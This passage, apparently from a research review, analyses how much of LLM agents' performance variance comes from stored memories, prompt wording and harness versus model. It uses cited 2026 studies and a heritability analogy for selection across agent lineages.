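Only part of the 21% comes from the content of the memories. The experiment had no placebo to measure the effect of adding text by itself. A memory paired with a random question corrected 11.8% of the answers that had been wrong without it and made 14.5% of the right ones wrong. Some of these memories happened to contain useful information, so the effect of irrelevant text is probably smaller than these figures.

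Changes in wording alone can account for a large share of the variation in a model's behavior. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered test questions with typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes that preserved their meaning. They used the law of total variance to divide the variance in correctness between the question and its wording. Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

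Yet even the most harmful change in each category lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 2.6 points on average. Rewording can fix some answers and spoil others, and these changes cancel out in the average but still add to the variance. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so the share of variance they attribute to wording also includes ordinary variation between runs and is an upper limit.

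### Why the same memory helps in one place and not in another

When Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison in a new session with the memory at random positions, the extra gain on questions the memory answered rose from +0.33 to +0.50. The gain was +0.60 with a second model, Gemma 4 31B, and +0.35 with the original model in the same session. It varied in size but stayed clearly positive.

Yang and colleagues had used the correct answers to find the pairs, which might have exaggerated the effect. To check this, they had a model pick useful memories without seeing the answers. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 50.0% on 32 pairs that the original method had missed, and fell from 14.3% to 11.9% on 42 comparison pairs.

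The form of the memory mattered because shorter versions often left out the answer. The next table covers 135 pairs in which the full page contained the answer. The "structured record" is a short form with fields such as trigger, action and lesson.

| Form of the memory | Median tokens | Still contains the answer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page record | 8,344 | 100% | +0.34 |
| Last 4,096 tokens | 4,096 | 84% | +0.31 |
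| Last 1,024 tokens | 1,024 | 48% | +0.19 |
| Last part, cut to the summary's length | 282 | 29% | +0.08 |
| Summary | 282 | 18% | +0.03 |
| Structured record | 216 | 13% | −0.04 |

Across the shortened forms, the gain was 0.32 when the text still contained the answer and −0.02 when it didn't. Yang and colleagues also added filler to make every prompt equally long, and the gains were 0.35 for full records, 0.04 for summaries and 0.01 for structured records, so length doesn't explain the full record's advantage. The questions were factual, though, and structured records are better suited to lessons about procedures than to facts.

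The model failed on 54% of the questions for which it had the answer in its context. Without those failures, the memory would have explained 79% of the variance instead of 14.5%. The failures were more common when the page contained the exact answer (60%) than when the answer matched only after small formatting changes (50%), so lenient matching doesn't explain them.

The gain also depended on the memory's position, averaging 0.30 in the middle of the context and 0.43 at either end. Changing which model wrote the memories had no detectable effect. Two models each wrote summaries and structured records, and each answered questions using both models' versions. The results rule out an effect of more than 0.038 from the writer or from a model reading its own memories. By comparison, the two readers differed by 0.098 when both had the full records. But the experiment is a weak test of whether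 the writer matters, because the condensed memories barely helped either reader.

Yang and colleagues also divided up the variance of ΔU itself:

ΔU = μ + memory effect + question effect + interaction + residual

Here μ is the overall average. The memory effect is large if a memory helps with most questions, and the question effect is large if most memories help with a question. The interaction is the fit between a particular memory and a particular question. These parts could not be estimated from the main experiment because its repeated runs never differed, which left no residual for comparison. The repeat with random positions provided a residual. In 284 pairs, the memory and question effects together accounted for 55% of the variance, the interaction for 32%, and position and random variation in the model's output for 13%.

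These percentages divide the variation in how much memories helped, not the variation in what the model did. A memory that added 0.3 to the success rate on every task would have no variance in its effect, but it would still account for some of the variance in success. Yang and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and the 32% may be specific to this sample because they chose about half of the pairs for their good fit.

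Finding that a memory helps on one task and hurts on another does not prove an interaction between memory and task. In simulations with no interaction, 54% to 92% of memories did both, because some tasks raised the effect of every memory and others lowered it.

### Dividing performance between the model and the harness

Several groups have divided agents' performance between the model and the harness, which gives some sense of scale. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used public results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. In the full set of 166 runs, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness, so it is often impossible to separate the model's effect from the harness's. Bulut therefore relied mainly on 35 runs in which every model appears in at least two harnesses and every harness is paired with at least two models.

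In this sample, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the harness for 14%, and the particular pairing of the two for 5%. With only ten models and ten harnesses, the intervals are wide, at 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where more models had run in several harnesses, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, repeating each combination three times. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the specific pairing of model and harness for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

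*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), reports a much smaller share for the harness. In more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks, the harness accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability and 30.1% for the task and its breadth. But the study compared only two harnesses, and harnesses that differed more could have produced a larger share.

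All of these figures depend on which models and harnesses the researchers included. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are about equally capable and the tasks are long. On one software benchmark, six leading models in the same harness scored within 4.9 points of each other, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from a change of harness. Bulut's result is consistent with this, because the SWE-bench submissions span almost three years, so the models differ more and account for a bigger share of the variation. In Wang and colleagues' tests on long patient histories, the variance between harnesses was 0.64 times the variance between models when they included all five models, but 1.45 times when they included only three.

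An extreme case comes from a benchmark on extracting trade records. In its original form, two leading models had identical average scores of 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness handled retries, duplicates and submission, and the scoring checked the output's form but not its accuracy. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) left those decisions to the models and scored the records against the right answers. Eight models then scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. The share of the variation in scores explained by the model thus rose from almost nothing to a great deal, although the models themselves had not changed.

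The harness is only a rough proxy for stored state. Much of it, such as the tools and the stopping rules, has nothing to do with memory, so the harness could explain much more of the variation than memory does. But memory could also explain more than the harness, because a harness comparison may involve no stored state at all. Wang and colleagues, for example, hid each run from the others, so no run was a successor in the sense used here. Even within a run, the harnesses rarely differed in how they handled the agent's history. They summarized it in only 2% to 5% of runs, and on the patient histories their scores differed mainly because some harnesses more often ended without an answer.

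Ríos-García and colleagues tested stored state more directly by placing parts of successful earlier runs in the agent's context. On routine computational work, one or two early steps were enough to raise the score. On harder tasks, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. The 1.5% figure for the harness is therefore not an upper limit on the effect of a loaded trajectory.

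### The analogy with heritability

Biologists use a similar ratio called heritability, the fraction of a trait's variation within a population that genetic differences explain. It also depends on the population and its environment. Genes are essential for growing two legs, but the number of legs has a heritability near zero in humans because most of the variation comes from accidents and surgery. Likewise, a file that every agent loads explains none of the variation in behavior between them, however much they depend on it.

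Heritability also helps predict how fast selection changes a population. In sexual reproduction, each parent passes on half of its genes, and useful combinations can break up. An agent's memory can pass to its successor whole, as a genome does in a clone, so the combined effect of all its notes passes on too. Under this kind of copying,

response to selection = variance share × selection differential

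The selection differential is how far the selected agents' average outcome exceeds the population's. The response is how far their successors' average exceeds it.

Suppose half of the agents carry a note that gives them a 60% success rate, and the other half carry one that gives them 40%. Each agent attempts one task, and the experimenter copies only those that succeed. The success rate is 50% across the population and 100% among the selected agents, so the selection differential is 50 points. The notes explain 4% of the variance in success, so the predicted response is 0.04 × 50 = 2 points. Counting the notes gives the same result. Of the successful agents, 60% carry the better note, so their successors succeed 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52% of the time.

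Selection is faster if the experimenter judges each agent on ten tasks and copies the better half. The note then accounts for 29% of the variance in the agents' scores, and the selected half scores about 14.7 points above the population mean. The formula predicts a response of 4.3 points, slightly below the exact figure of 4.7, because it assumes that the expected quality of an agent's note rises linearly with its score, which is only approximately true here. If selection continues until every agent carries the better note, the note's share of the variance falls to zero and the improvement stops.

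Lineages of real agents may break several assumptions behind this calculation:

- **Successors receive an exact copy.** Many agents rewrite their memories, and the experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed that repeated rewriting can make lessons worse.
- **The memory works equally well for the successor.** A new model, harness or kind of task can change its effect or reverse it. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse on spreadsheets with skills that had helped a small Qwen model.
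- **Agents with different memories work under the same conditions.** If the agents with the better note also run on a stronger model, the note will get credit for the model, and copying it to a weaker one will bring less improvement than the formula predicts.
- **Each successor has one predecessor.** Agents that share a skill library can combine files from several others, and a file that helps in one combination may not help in another.
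- **Only selection changes the population.** Agents also write new lessons as they work, so their successors may improve or get worse even if every agent leaves the same number of copies.
- **The population is large.** In a group of 20 agents, like those in the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, chance can easily outweigh a predicted gain of two points.
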